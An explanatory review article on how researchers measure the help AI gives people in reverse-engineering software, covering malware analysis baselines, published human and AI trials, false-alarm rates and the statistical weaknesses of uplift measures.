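# Measuring How Much AI Helps People Reverse-Engineer Software: Malware Analysis Baselines and Their Limits for Exploit Development

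## What reverse engineering is and what uplift means

Software reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does, and how, without its source code. Security staff do it to malicious software, whose source code is rarely published, and to proprietary applications, the firmware inside routers and cameras, and old programs that no longer have documentation. The practice began in military and industrial settings. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) dates its start as a discipline within software engineering to a definition that Chikofsky and Cross published in 1990. It is still laborious work for specialists, who need to know file formats, processor instruction sets, how compilers behave and how operating systems work internally.

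Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read code. Researchers have tested them on reverse engineering since at least 2022, when Pearce and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex model a "pop quiz" about code. Codex showed promise on simple questions but was not reliable. Models have improved a great deal since then, but how much they add to what people can do is a separate question. Answering it requires a human baseline, which is a measurement of how people perform on a task without AI. Researchers can then compare that baseline with the performance of people who have AI, or of AI working alone.

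### What compilation removes and what tools give back

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, where they name variables and functions, declare what type of data each variable holds and leave comments. A compiler translates the source code into machine instructions and produces a file called a binary. The compiler drops the comments, since the processor doesn't need them to run the program. Most released software also lacks the names of variables and functions, unless the developer includes them as debugging information. Most type information is lost too, so nothing marks four bytes as a date or a price. *SoK* (2026), a review of 246 papers on AI and binaries, also lists the program's abstractions and design intent among the losses. Compilers also rearrange code to make it run faster, and the same source code can produce quite different binaries depending on the compiler, its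 settings and the target processor.

Take an invented one-line function in C:

```
/* seconds until the licence ends */
int time_left(int expiry, int now) { return expiry - now; }
```

A disassembler turns machine instructions into assembly language, a readable notation with one line per instruction. For this function, on an ordinary PC processor, it might print:

```
mov eax, edi
sub eax, esi
ret
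```

In words: copy the first input, subtract the second, return the result. A decompiler goes further and produces approximate source code:

```
int sub_1130(int a1, int a2) { return a1 - a2; }
```

The decompiler has recovered the arithmetic, but nothing in its output mentions time or a licence, and `sub_1130` and `a1` are placeholders it generated. The analyst has to work out that `a1` is an expiry date, usually by looking at which other parts of the program call the function and what values they pass. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) counts missing names as one of the two main difficulties in decompilation, and describes LmPa, an early system that uses a language model to address it. The model proposes names for variables, and conventional program analysis then refines and checks them.

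Disassembly and decompilation are forms of static analysis, which means reading a program without running it. Dynamic analysis means running the program, normally in an isolated environment, and observing which files it opens, which servers it contacts or what values it holds in memory. Static analysis can reach every part of a program, including code that almost never runs, but programmers can disguise their code, and some jumps depend on values that exist only during a run. Dynamic analysis shows how the program really behaves, but only for the inputs and conditions the analyst tried, so a program that waits for a certain date will look harmless on every other day. Analysts therefore alternate between the two. Much malware is packed, with its real code compressed or encrypted until the program starts, so an analyst may run it, capture the unpacked code and return to static analysis.

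### How reverse engineers work

*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019), presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2020, describes in detail how practitioners combine these methods. It draws on interviews with 16 people who had at least three years' experience. Eleven mainly looked for vulnerabilities, four mainly analysed malware and one did both. Each went through a recent job again on a shared screen while the interviewer asked about every decision, though three used practice puzzles instead because their real work was confidential. Sessions averaged 70 minutes.

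The study divides the work it observed into three phases. In the *overview*, the analyst tries to learn roughly how an unfamiliar program is laid out. Fifteen of the 16 analysts listed the text strings in the binary and the system functions it calls, and seven ran the program to watch its ordinary behaviour.

The next step is *sub-component scanning*, in which the analyst picks out the parts that look promising and skims them for familiar patterns, called beacons. One malware analyst spotted the addresses of three well-known websites near code that sends web requests, and concluded that the malware was checking for an internet connection.

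*Focused experimentation* begins once the analyst has a specific question. Thirteen analysts ran the program under chosen conditions to test a prediction. One suspected that a piece of malware used the Blowfish encryption algorithm, so he ran both the malware and a public implementation of Blowfish on the same file of zeros and compared the results. Analysts use the answers to guide further scanning, and repeat these two phases until they have what the job requires.

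Reverse engineers mostly use static methods for the overview and the scanning, and dynamic methods for the experiments. Reading line by line was a fallback. Nine participants did it, when the code was simple or the program was hard to run, and the interviewers saw nobody read more than 50 lines that way. Some participants also accepted a less accurate view of the program because it was easier to read. One spent most of his time in decompiled code even though he knew the decompiler made mistakes. When it showed him an infinite loop that made no sense, he assumed the decompiler was wrong.

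Sixteen interviews can show the range of what experts do but not how common or effective each habit is, a limit acknowledged in the paper. People who rework a problem they have already solved may also leave out their wrong turns. *RE-Mind* instead recorded 39 novices and 33 experts working on two unfamiliar binaries for a total of 16,325 minutes, close to four hours per person. The task was static, so the data are more relevant to overview and scanning than to experiments with a running program.

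### One skill, two uses

Votipka and colleagues were surprised to see malware analysts and vulnerability hunters follow the same process, although vulnerability hunters looked at functions that manage memory and malware analysts looked at network calls. When people call reverse engineering dual-use, they mean that the same process serves both groups. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes the general point in biology that a capability is neutral in itself and becomes risky through what someone intends and does with it.

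Malware analysis and exploit development differ more clearly in their purposes and end products than in their methods. Malware analysis starts from a program suspected of being malicious, and its purpose is to detect, report or undo what that program does. The analyst produces a written report, a signature that security software can match against other files, or a means of recovery. Exploit development starts from a flaw, often in a legitimate program, and its purpose is to produce an exploit, which is a working way to misuse the program through that flaw. Vulnerability discovery falls between the two, since whoever finds a flaw can report it to the vendor or keep it for an attack. The interviews compared malware analysis only with vulnerability discovery, so the process those two share does not show how much malware analysis has in common with building an exploit.

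Dual use also shapes how companies sell AI. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests than the standard version and can reverse-engineer binaries. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, it helps professionals examine compiled software for signs of malware and for vulnerabilities. OpenAI offers it through a programme that verifies users' identities, which makes sense when a defender and an attacker could make the same request.

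### Dangerous capabilities and uplift

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could give substantial help towards serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out the idea early and distinguished it from alignment evaluation, which assesses how inclined a model is to use its abilities harmfully. The paper's description of cyber-offence includes discovering vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. It does not mention reverse engineering by name, but finding flaws in software without its source code depends on reverse engineering.

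*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists several evaluation methods: knowledge tests, simulated networks, forecasts, uplift studies and capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, which are security puzzles solved by recovering a hidden string. Of these, only uplift studies measure how much AI improves a user's performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reserves uplift studies mainly for cases where simpler substitutes give little information about how much a model would help different attackers.

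Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with AI access and what similar people achieve without it. Its measured size depends heavily on what the people without AI may use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting them use search engines, documentation and other common resources, because taking these away lowers the baseline and makes the AI look more useful than it is. For reverse engineers, common resources include a disassembler and a decompiler.

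Uplift as defined above can be zero or negative, although the word implies a gain. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call it a misnomer because some studies find that AI access does not raise performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral term "treatment effect".

### Four ways to state one result

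Suppose 40 analysts receive the same suspicious binary, and 20 of them, chosen at random, may use an AI assistant. Each analyst must identify what the program does and write a report, which graders mark out of ten. An analyst costs $60 an hour, and the AI costs another $90 per analyst. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16 of 20 (80%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 5 percentage points higher |
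| Average time | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 2 times as fast |
| Average report mark | 7 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 | 1 point lower |
| Average cost | $120 | $150 | $30 higher |

One trial has produced a slight gain, a large gain and two losses. These results can occur together because the AI may quickly supply a plausible account and the analyst may stop there, leaving a less thorough report. A team with a long queue of samples would want the AI because it halved the time, while a team that needs thorough reports on a fixed budget would do better without it. The success rates alone wouldn't justify a decision, since one extra success in 20 could easily be due to chance.

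The time figure also depends on whose times the study averages. If it includes only the analysts who succeeded, an AI that helps weaker analysts succeed slowly can appear to slow people down, because those analysts' long times now enter the average.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose expressing uplift in a standard form, as performance with AI divided by performance without it. They argue that because this ratio has no units, results can be compared across different tasks and measures. In the invented trial, however, the ratios still conflict, with gains in success (1.06) and speed (2) but losses in report quality (0.86) and cost (0.8, inverted so that higher is better). Ratios also depend heavily on the starting point. A rise from 80% to 85% gives 1.06 and a rise from 1% to 6% gives 6, though both are gains of 5 percentage points.

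When nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That seems right if the true unaided success rate is zero, but a small trial cannot establish that. If ten people try unaided and all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

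Published studies also report uplift in different forms. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates trials on chemical, biological and related risks. One trial, with 57 novices, reports a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. Another reports ratios of 2.53 and 1.70 for two of Anthropic's Claude models, and an older one compares group averages and finds no significant difference. Ranking these effects by size would require the raw results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* calls uplift poorly defined and recommends measuring success at several points during a task instead of using one summary figure.

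For cyberattacks, Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where AI improves people's skills so that more of them can mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attacks become faster and more numerous. They assess the burden on an attacker by the time, effort and knowledge an attack requires and the difficulty of operating at scale. Novices' success rate is evidence of capability uplift, while the ratio of experts' times with and without AI is evidence of throughput uplift, so the choice of measure partly determines which risk a study can detect.

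### Three comparisons

In another invented test, the AI from the trial attempts the same binary alone, as an agent (a model that operates tools over many steps without a person). It succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts, while an older version of the model succeeds in 6.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Person against person with AI | 80% against 85%: a gain of 5 points |
| Person against agent | 80% against 60%: the agent is 20 points worse |
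| Model against model | 30% against 60%: the newer model scores twice as high |

All three statements hold for the same AI on the same binary, but only the gain of 5 points measures uplift to people. It is also the hardest of the three to obtain, because researchers have to recruit comparable participants, assign them at random and keep the control group away from tools that anyone can open in a browser. The model may also change before the study ends. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies, and the studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants.

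Comparing an agent's performance with that of people helps show whether AI could do the work in an analyst's place. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on two binaries that human analysts had already studied, and it states that it evaluates autonomous agents rather than teams of humans and LLMs. Such results can still hint at uplift. If an agent solves a task alone and anyone can start it, a novice with access should get about as far as the agent does. But the novice may be unable to tell a wrong answer from a right one, or may overrule a right one. An agent that fails alone may also still save an expert hours. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want trials to compare people with AI, people without it, and the AI alone, which would show whether the people contributed anything or only passed on the model's output.

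Comparisons between models are the easiest to run, because researchers can repeat the same tasks on each new release. They cause confusion partly because of how people use the word "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next. A newer model's higher score does not imply that users will do better. Its extra successes may be on binaries that analysts could already handle unaided, or they may come from contamination, meaning that the model was trained on the test material or something close to it.

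## Malware analysis as a baseline task

Malware analysis is routine paid work that ends in a verdict or a report, so researchers can watch people do it and grade the result. *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice*, by Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, counts both deciding whether a program is malicious and determining what it can do as malware analysis. An analyst may take seconds to do the first and then days to do the second, so a published time or success rate means little unless the reader knows which job the study measured.

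### From triage to report

Botacin (2024) surveyed 21 professional malware analysts and describes the role as collecting, triaging, understanding and reporting threats. These steps produce different outputs, which an evaluator has to check in different ways.

In triage, the analyst decides whether a file deserves further attention. *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports that a typical antivirus company receives more than 350,000 suspicious programs a day, far more than people could examine. The analyst usually works from an automated report that combines a record of the file running in an isolated system, called a sandbox, with facts from the file itself, such as its text strings. The analyst then clears the file, flags it, or passes it on for deeper analysis. Evaluators can test analysts on files whose status is already known, counting the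 malware they clear and the harmless files they flag.

A file that needs further study after triage goes to a contained lab for dynamic analysis, which produces a list of what the program did when it ran. A colleague can repeat the run to check the list. An empty list is weak evidence that the file is harmless, because some malware detects the lab and stays inactive. Yong Wong and colleagues describe such evasive samples as still a daunting challenge. An empty list may also result from an AI agent's mistake. Zeltser (2026) warns in *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* that an agent may treat a tool that crashed or timed out as one that found nothing.

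The analyst then turns to the code, unpacks it if necessary, decodes hidden strings and works out what the important functions do. This stage produces an explanation of how the malware works, and often a small script that decrypts its data. The script is easy to check, since it either yields readable text or it doesn't. The explanation is harder to check because a program can, for example, contain a routine for deleting files and never call it. Zeltser suggests asking whether the evidence for a claim is a string, code capable of the behaviour, or the sample actually doing it.

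Finally, the analyst writes a report that lists indicators (file names, server addresses and other traces of an infection) and often includes a signature for security software. A team can test the signature on infected and clean files. Zeltser advises checking that each indicator came from the sample and not from the help text of an analysis tool. To grade the whole report, somebody has to list the facts a good report would contain and decide how much each one should count.

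In Zeltser's guide, an agent can draft work at each of these stages, but the analyst must verify the findings and answer for the conclusions, even when the agent plans and runs the analysis. Any fair measure of how long analysis takes with AI therefore has to include the time spent checking the AI's work.

### Why evaluators find it convenient

A study can use malware analysis as its task without asking participants to attack anything. In *REx86*, Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025) had students analyse a malware sample, and their university's ethics board classed the study as minimal risk. A trial of exploit development would have to ask participants to build something harmful or a safe imitation.

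A reasonable number of people can analyze malware, since universities teach it and companies employ analysts, but professionals are expensive and hard to recruit. In *Empirical Studies on Adversarial Reverse Engineering with Students*, Zhang, De Sutter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 studies of people doing or discussing reverse engineering, and only four gave participants a malware task. The largest of these had 30 participants, and the others had between 6 and 11. Students are cheaper and easier to reach, but Zhang and colleagues caution that students' experience and skills differ from those of professionals. A student baseline may therefore be too low for judging what AI adds to professional work.

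Researchers can often establish the right answer as well. If they write the sample themselves, they have its source code, as with Lea and colleagues' specimen and the synthetic malware tasks in SRE-Bench, a later benchmark. Malware from actual attacks is more realistic, and for many samples a security company has already published an analysis to grade against, but these analyses have gaps. In *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI*, Apvrille and Nakov (2025) used AI to help examine a Linux sample called Devura and found that an attacker could use its arguments to run Linux commands, which the published human analysis had not mentioned. A grader who treated that analysis as complete would have given no credit for the discovery. Published analyses also carry a risk of contamination, since the model may have seen them in training.

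For collections of hundreds of files, the usual substitute for manual analysis is the combined verdict of many antivirus engines. This takes little effort, but it is least reliable for the files on which the engines disagree, where an analyst's judgement matters most.

### How long the work takes

Published times run from half a minute to two working weeks, because they describe different tasks.

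| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Classify a file as malicious or harmless from its static and dynamic features | Often under 30 seconds |
| Answer common questions about a decompiled snippet of under 150 lines | 39 minutes on average |
| Fully understand one sample | 1 to 10 days |

Aonzo and colleagues cite the classification figure from an earlier study of professional analysts, and Votipka and colleagues cite the snippet figure. Apvrille and Nakov give the range for a full sample and say the time depends on the sample's complexity and originality, but they provide no timing data. Assuming eight-hour days, the top of that range is nearly 10,000 times as long as a 30-second classification. A tool could halve the time for one of these tasks without changing the time for the others.

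### Two trials from before language models

In *Helping Johnny To Analyze Malware* (2016), Yakdan, Dechand and colleagues tested whether more readable decompiler output helps people understand malware. They compared Hex-Rays, the leading commercial decompiler, with two of their own, DREAM and an improved version called DREAM++. Twenty-one students who had taken a practical malware course completed the study, along with nine of the 31 professional analysts they invited.

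Participants analysed six pieces of real malware, including a decryption routine from Stuxnet and the part of Simda that generates the internet addresses of its control servers. To avoid choosing code that suited their own tools, the researchers asked three outside analysts for snippets from their work. Each participant used each decompiler on one medium and one hard task, in an order that varied between participants, so differences in skill could not favour one tool. *A Human-Centric Approach For Binary Code Decompilation* (Yakdan, 2018) gives the detailed results. A pass means a score above 70%, the level at which the researchers judged an answer useful to a malware team.

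| Decompiler | Students: average score | Students: tasks passed | Professionals: average score | Professionals: tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays | 38% | 11 of 42 | 61% | 9 of 18 |
| DREAM | 51% | 16 of 42 | 79% | 15 of 18 |
| DREAM++ | 70% | 30 of 42 | 85% | 15 of 18 |

Students passed 26% of tasks with Hex-Rays and 71% with DREAM++. A better decompiler produced this gain of 45 percentage points without any language model, so the control group's choice of decompiler can greatly affect the uplift an AI trial reports. Professionals also did better with DREAM++, but there were only nine of them, and the difference from Hex-Rays was not statistically significant. The graders were not blind. The answers quoted variable names and described loops, which could reveal the decompiler, and the graders belonged to the team that had built two of the three decompilers.

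The times are even harder to interpret, because Yakdan counted only the times of students who passed. On one of the Stuxnet tasks, the median time was 19 minutes with Hex-Rays and 30 minutes with DREAM++, but only one of seven students passed with Hex-Rays, compared with six of eight with DREAM++. There were too few successes for a statistical test of speed.

Aonzo and colleagues instead studied triage, using an online game. Their 110 players, 72 novices and 38 experts, had 60 minutes to classify 20 files as malicious or harmless. Each file started with a blank report and 20 points. Players could reveal up to 15 groups of facts, such as network traffic or text strings, and lost a point for each group that contained anything. They earned the remaining points only if their verdict was correct. Losing points discouraged players from revealing everything, so their choices showed which evidence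 they valued.

Experts and novices preferred roughly the same evidence, mostly records of what the program did when it ran. Novices made more mistakes, and experts looked at much more evidence before they declared a file harmless, since they had to rule out any sign of bad intent. The researchers also trained two machine-learning classifiers on 21,944 reports. Both did about as well as an average expert when they had every available fact, but worse than random guessing when they had only the facts that particular experts had chosen to see.

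The classifiers depended on evidence that people rarely opened, so despite equal scores, they could not necessarily take over from an expert partway through a case. The game also measured only the verdict, so a player could classify every file correctly and still be unable to explain how any of them worked.

### The REx86 classroom trial

Lea and colleagues ran a trial with language models. They wanted an assistant for analysts who cannot send code to an outside company, so they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model that runs on one high-end gaming graphics card, on 5,981 examples about assembly code. They called the result REx86. They said they aimed to build a useful local tool, not to rival the largest commercial models, so the trial does not show what those models can do.

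The participants were undergraduates in the thirteenth week of a malware course. In the fictional scenario, the government had banned all references to small mammals, and the students had to find the purpose of a newly discovered program. Lea and colleagues wrote the program, which adds squirrel websites to the browser history, saves a coded manifesto in praise of squirrels, tries to create a user account called "squirrellover" and repeatedly opens a picture of a squirrel. To solve the task, a student had to recognise that the program was meant to incriminate whoever ran it.

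Everyone had three hours and a copy of the program opened in a standard reverse-engineering tool. The control group had no model. The other two groups, one using REx86 and the other the original, untuned Qwen, also had comments that their model had written into the code and a chat window for asking it questions. Of the 63 students who agreed to take part, the researchers excluded three with empty surveys and 17 who had done poorly on earlier assignments. If AI helps weaker students most, excluding those 17 would hide some of the benefit.

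| Group | Students | Solve rate | Count that fits the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| REx86 | 16 | 53.33% | 8 of 15 |
| Untuned model | 18 | 31.25% | 5 of 16 |
| No model | 9 | 33.33% | 3 of 9 |

The solve rates seem to leave out three students, since no whole number of students out of 16 gives 53.33% and none out of 18 gives 31.25%. The counts in the last column do give these rates, and they also reproduce the published p-value of 0.189 for REx86 against the untuned model. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers conventionally look for less than 0.05. The published p-value for REx86 against no model is 0.916, but that fits a test of whether the REx86 group did worse. Testing whether it did better, which was the intended question, gives about 0.30 from the same counts. Neither comparison is statistically significant.

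A trial this small could detect only a very large effect. With three successes among nine control students, the REx86 group would have needed 12 out of 15, or 80%, to pass the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The control rate is also uncertain, since three out of nine is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 70%. If the true rates were 33% and 53%, a trial would need about 80 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is therefore consistent with either a large benefit from REx86 or no benefit.

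One measure did reach significance (p = 0.031). Students with REx86 agreed more strongly than those with the untuned model that their model had helped them understand individual lines of code. This rating is an opinion about the tool, which the control group could not give. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly on understanding the program as a whole. Lea and colleagues present the trial as initial evidence and call for replication with professionals and real malware. A larger trial of the same design would still have tested only one program, where success depends on a single insight.

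### False alarms

Every file in the decompiler study and the classroom trial was malware, and the participants knew it, so an analyst who suspected everything was not penalized. In ordinary work, most files are harmless, and each false alarm takes up someone's time.

Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms directly in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*. For their benchmark, BinaryAudit, they added backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to take control) to open-source network programs and compiled the result. They gave AI agents the binaries and free reverse-engineering tools, and in most tasks asked them to locate the malicious function. A skilled person could find backdoors of this kind relatively easily. The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks.

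The benchmark also included clean binaries, and the models reported nonexistent problems in them 28% of the time. Suppose a company scans 100,000 programs, of which 100 contain a backdoor. A detector with a 49% success rate and a 28% false-alarm rate would find 49 of the backdoors and raise about 28,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 570 would be real. Grabowski and colleagues would want a false-alarm rate below 0.001% in practice. At that rate, the same scan would produce about one false alarm, and nearly every alert would be real.

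Detection rates alone would not distinguish these two detectors. Newer models may well score higher on BinaryAudit, but a higher detection rate is an improvement only if false alarms do not rise with it.

Some failures occurred even when the model looked in the right place. In one binary, Claude Opus 4.6 found the function with the backdoor and saw that it ran system commands, but concluded that this was a normal feature without checking where the commands came from. In another case, Gemini 3 Pro described in detail a backdoor that did not exist. Both accounts were fluent and specific, so an analyst would have to check the code to judge them.

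False alarms also occur inside reports on real malware. Apvrille and Nakov describe an AI that invented two commands for a piece of malware, and one that said code for printing a network card's address manipulated the address. A marking scheme that only awards points for correct facts would not penalise either mistake, but a defender who acted on them could waste hours searching for activity that never happened.

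### Quality within a budget

Analysts rarely have time to read a whole program. Aonzo and colleagues built that constraint into their game by putting a price on evidence. In *TRIAGE-CPG*, Sava, Küchler and colleagues (2026) apply a similar limit to AI. They collected 1,000 Windows programs, half of them malware, with an average of about 1,200 functions each. Their system ranks each program's functions by a fixed formula and gives the model the top tenth, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 75. The model may then choose up to 30 more to read before it classifies the program as benign, suspicious or malicious. Programs classified as suspicious are sent for deeper analysis.

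The best of eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read about 40 functions per program in the final test on 600 files. It flagged 65% of the malware, sent another 12% for deeper analysis and cleared 94% of the harmless files. Gemma 4 26B flagged 88% of the malware but cleared fewer than four in ten harmless files. DeepSeek V4 Pro marked 41% of all files as suspicious, and fewer than half of those were malware, so its queue for human analysts contained a slightly smaller share of malware than the original collection.

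Reading more code did not consistently improve the results. While developing the system, Sava and colleagues varied the maximum number of functions in the starting set and tested a cheaper model on 100 malicious and 100 harmless files.

| Maximum in starting set | Average functions read | Malware not flagged | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35.5 | 13 | 23 |
| 75 | 44.8 | 11 | 31 |
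| 100 | 52.0 | 9 | 33 |

With more code to read, the model flagged four more malicious files and ten more harmless ones. The numbers are small, but they suggest that giving a model more code may lead it to flag more files without helping it tell malicious files from harmless ones. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed infection does compared with a wasted investigation. An analyst can still correct a false alarm later, but missed malware leaves the queue and may never be checked again.

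The budget counts functions read, not minutes or dollars, and leaves out the work of decompiling the program. Half the files were malware, a far higher share than in normal intake, so the queues would contain many more harmless files in practice. Sava and colleagues used antivirus engines to label the files. They labeled a file harmless if no engine flagged it and malware if at least ten did, and discarded the rest. The results therefore provide little evidence about the ambiguous files for which a "suspicious" verdict would be most useful.

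### Estimates of time saved

Apvrille, who works for the security vendor Fortinet, and Nakov report that AI assistance made their analyses clearly faster. They used r2ai, which connects language models to the disassembler Radare2, and compared their results on three Linux malware samples with published analyses that other researchers had done without AI.

| Sample | Estimated time without AI | Time with AI |
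|---|---|---|
| Devura | 3 to 4 days | 2 days |
| Goldoon | 4 to 5 days | 2 to 4 days |
| RudeDevil | 5 to 6 days | 3 to 4 days |

The times in the column without AI are estimates from experience. Apvrille and Nakov did not know how long the original researchers had taken, and they made their estimates after seeing the results. The times with AI are approximate too, because writing the paper slowed the analysis. Apvrille and Nakov acknowledge all this, say that precise measurement was impossible, and warn that any figure could be wrong by a day. Their cautious estimate of the saving on Goldoon is half a day, which is within that error.

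Their claims about quality are better supported, because readers can compare the findings point by point. They judged the AI-assisted analyses equal to or better than the published ones, provided that an experienced analyst guided the model throughout. On Goldoon, the AI explained the encryption better than the published analysis had, but it struggled to identify the web address the malware fetched its next file from. The models cost at most about $10 on a normal day, very little compared with an analyst's wages, so whether AI saves money depends almost entirely on how many days of work it saves, which they could not measure.

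Studies also often report how fast the software runs instead of measuring how much time it saves analysts. In *BinXSight*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, present their system, which summarises a binary of about 3,400 functions in 24 seconds on average. They asked 27 experts to judge the summaries and concluded that the summaries help people understand a program quickly. But the ratings do not show how long the experts would need to finish an analysis using the summaries, or how much of that time they would spend checking them.

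Sava and colleagues are more careful about their own system's reports. An AI judge found that the capabilities the reports described usually matched outside evidence, but the researchers state that only a human study could show whether the reports save analysts time or improve their decisions. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) likewise describes the benefit to human analysts as having been an open question until its researchers and their partners ran a larger trial, which used non-malicious binaries.

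## A controlled study of experts and novices with and without an LLM

Researchers at Arizona State University, the University of Padua and EURECOM, a French graduate school, ran that larger trial, with Zion Basque as lead author. Their paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026, according to EURECOM's publication record. They asked 48 people to reverse-engineer two small programs each, one with a language model and one without. With the model, novices earned marks for understanding at about twice the rate they did without it, while experts gained little.

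### How the trial worked

Basque and colleagues first surveyed 153 practitioners about how they used language models in reverse engineering. The researchers identified six uses from the answers: summarising a function, recognising a well-known algorithm, renaming functions, renaming variables, finding vulnerabilities and explaining library functions. They built all six into a plug-in for IDA Pro, the commercial tool that includes the Hex-Rays decompiler. Participants could right-click on a function and choose one of the six, or type a question into a chat window. The default model was GPT-4o, and the alternatives included GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro.

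Fifty-one of the survey's respondents took part in the trial. The researchers excluded three: one left an empty write-up, one wrote only irrelevant text, and one ran a program although the rules allowed only static analysis. Of the remaining 48 participants, half had described themselves as experts and half as novices. They worked remotely on a virtual desktop, which recorded 109 hours of their clicks, renamings and movements between functions.

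Each participant attempted both binaries in random order, and the platform switched off the AI features for one of them, chosen at random. The decompiler was available in both sessions, so the baseline is close to ordinary static analysis. Because the same people worked with and without AI, overall skill was the same in both conditions. However, the main statistical tests treated the sessions as independent samples, which usually loses some of the precision this design offers.

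The first binary, RPC, imitates a server that takes commands from other computers and encodes, compresses and encrypts the messages. The second, Secrets, is an encrypted file manager with its own command line. Each one protects a file called the flag and has deliberate weaknesses through which an ordinary user could read it. Participants had to explain in writing how to do this and were instructed not to submit the flag. The task therefore combined understanding a program with finding its weaknesses.

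### Equal difficulty and genuine expertise

The two binaries needed to be similarly difficult. If one were much easier and more of the AI sessions used it, the AI would look more useful than it was. Thirteen experienced reverse engineers who did not take part in the trial helped design and test the binaries. The researchers also compared the two binaries on standard software metrics.

| Measure | RPC | Secrets |
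|---|---|---|
| Functions | 26 | 26 |
| Lines of source code | 427 | 461 |
| Cyclomatic complexity (independent paths through the code) | 29 | 31 |
| Halstead difficulty (a formula using the variety and repetition of symbols in the code) | 139 | 141 |

After the trial, Basque and colleagues compared the sessions without AI and found no significant difference between the binaries in how much people understood (p = 0.68) or how fast (p = 0.47). The averages for all sessions, with and without AI, are weaker evidence that the binaries were comparable.

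| Group | RPC: score out of 8 | RPC: minutes | Secrets: score out of 8 | Secrets: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.38 | 65 | 4.21 | 69 |
| Novices | 3.79 | 71 | 2.46 | 70 |

Both groups scored more than a point higher on RPC. The AI may have helped more with that program, or RPC may have been easier. Random assignment should keep any resulting bias small, but the paper does not report how many novices had AI on each binary, so readers cannot check. The participants' opinions don't show whether RPC was easier, because the paper gives two counts of how many of the 48 agreed that the binaries were similarly hard, 43 in the text and 31 in the table of answers.

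The researchers also checked whether the self-described experts were better at the work. The experts reported an average of six years' experience and the novices two. The paper says that experts scored 4.79 and novices 3.12 in the sessions without AI (p = 0.001). But those scores match the averages across both binaries for all sessions, including the ones with AI, so the check seems to have used the whole data set. The division into experts and novices probably still holds, since AI appears to have helped novices more, which would have narrowed the gap. The mix-up matters more for the novices' rates, where the paper contradicts itself.

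### What earned a point

The understanding score ran from 0 to 8. Each binary had seven checkpoints worth a point each, and a fully correct solution earned an eighth point. On Secrets, for instance, a write-up got one point for mentioning that the program manages files, another for mentioning that it can encrypt them, and another for noticing that the encryption key was weak.

Two members of the design team marked all 96 write-ups independently. They gave identical marks to 82 of them and agreed on 753 of the 768 individual points, or 98%. Such close agreement is plausible because most checkpoints only required the write-up to mention a particular fact. It shows that the marking was consistent, but not that the rubric measured the right things. The paper does not report whether the graders knew which write-ups came from sessions with AI.

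The choice of checkpoints may have favoured the AI. Three of the eight points on RPC were for naming standard algorithms (Base64, run-length encoding and the Tiny Encryption Algorithm), and two on Secrets were for naming AES and the DJB2 hash function. Language models recognise published algorithms easily because their training data contain many copies of them. One novice was amazed that the model identified Base64 and the Tiny Encryption Algorithm almost instantly. Recognising a cipher is part of an analyst's job, but the gain might have been smaller if the rubric had given more points for the program's custom logic. Basque and colleagues do not report the gain for each checkpoint.

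The rubric also did not deduct points for false statements. A wrong claim could keep a participant from earning the eighth point, but it did not affect the other seven. Twenty write-ups contained at least one false statement, ten from sessions with AI and ten from sessions without.

### A rate can reward stopping early

The main results use the understanding rate, which is the understanding score divided by minutes spent. Basque and colleagues found that experts had higher rates than novices, so the measure reflects skill to some degree, but it also depends on when people decide to stop.

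Suppose an analyst earns three points in the first 20 minutes and four more in the next 50. If she stops after 20 minutes, her rate is 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15 points a minute. If she continues to the end, it is 7 ÷ 70 = 0.10. Continuing more than doubles what she understands but lowers her rate by a third. The rate falls whenever the easy points come first, as they probably did here, since some checkpoints required only a general description of the program.

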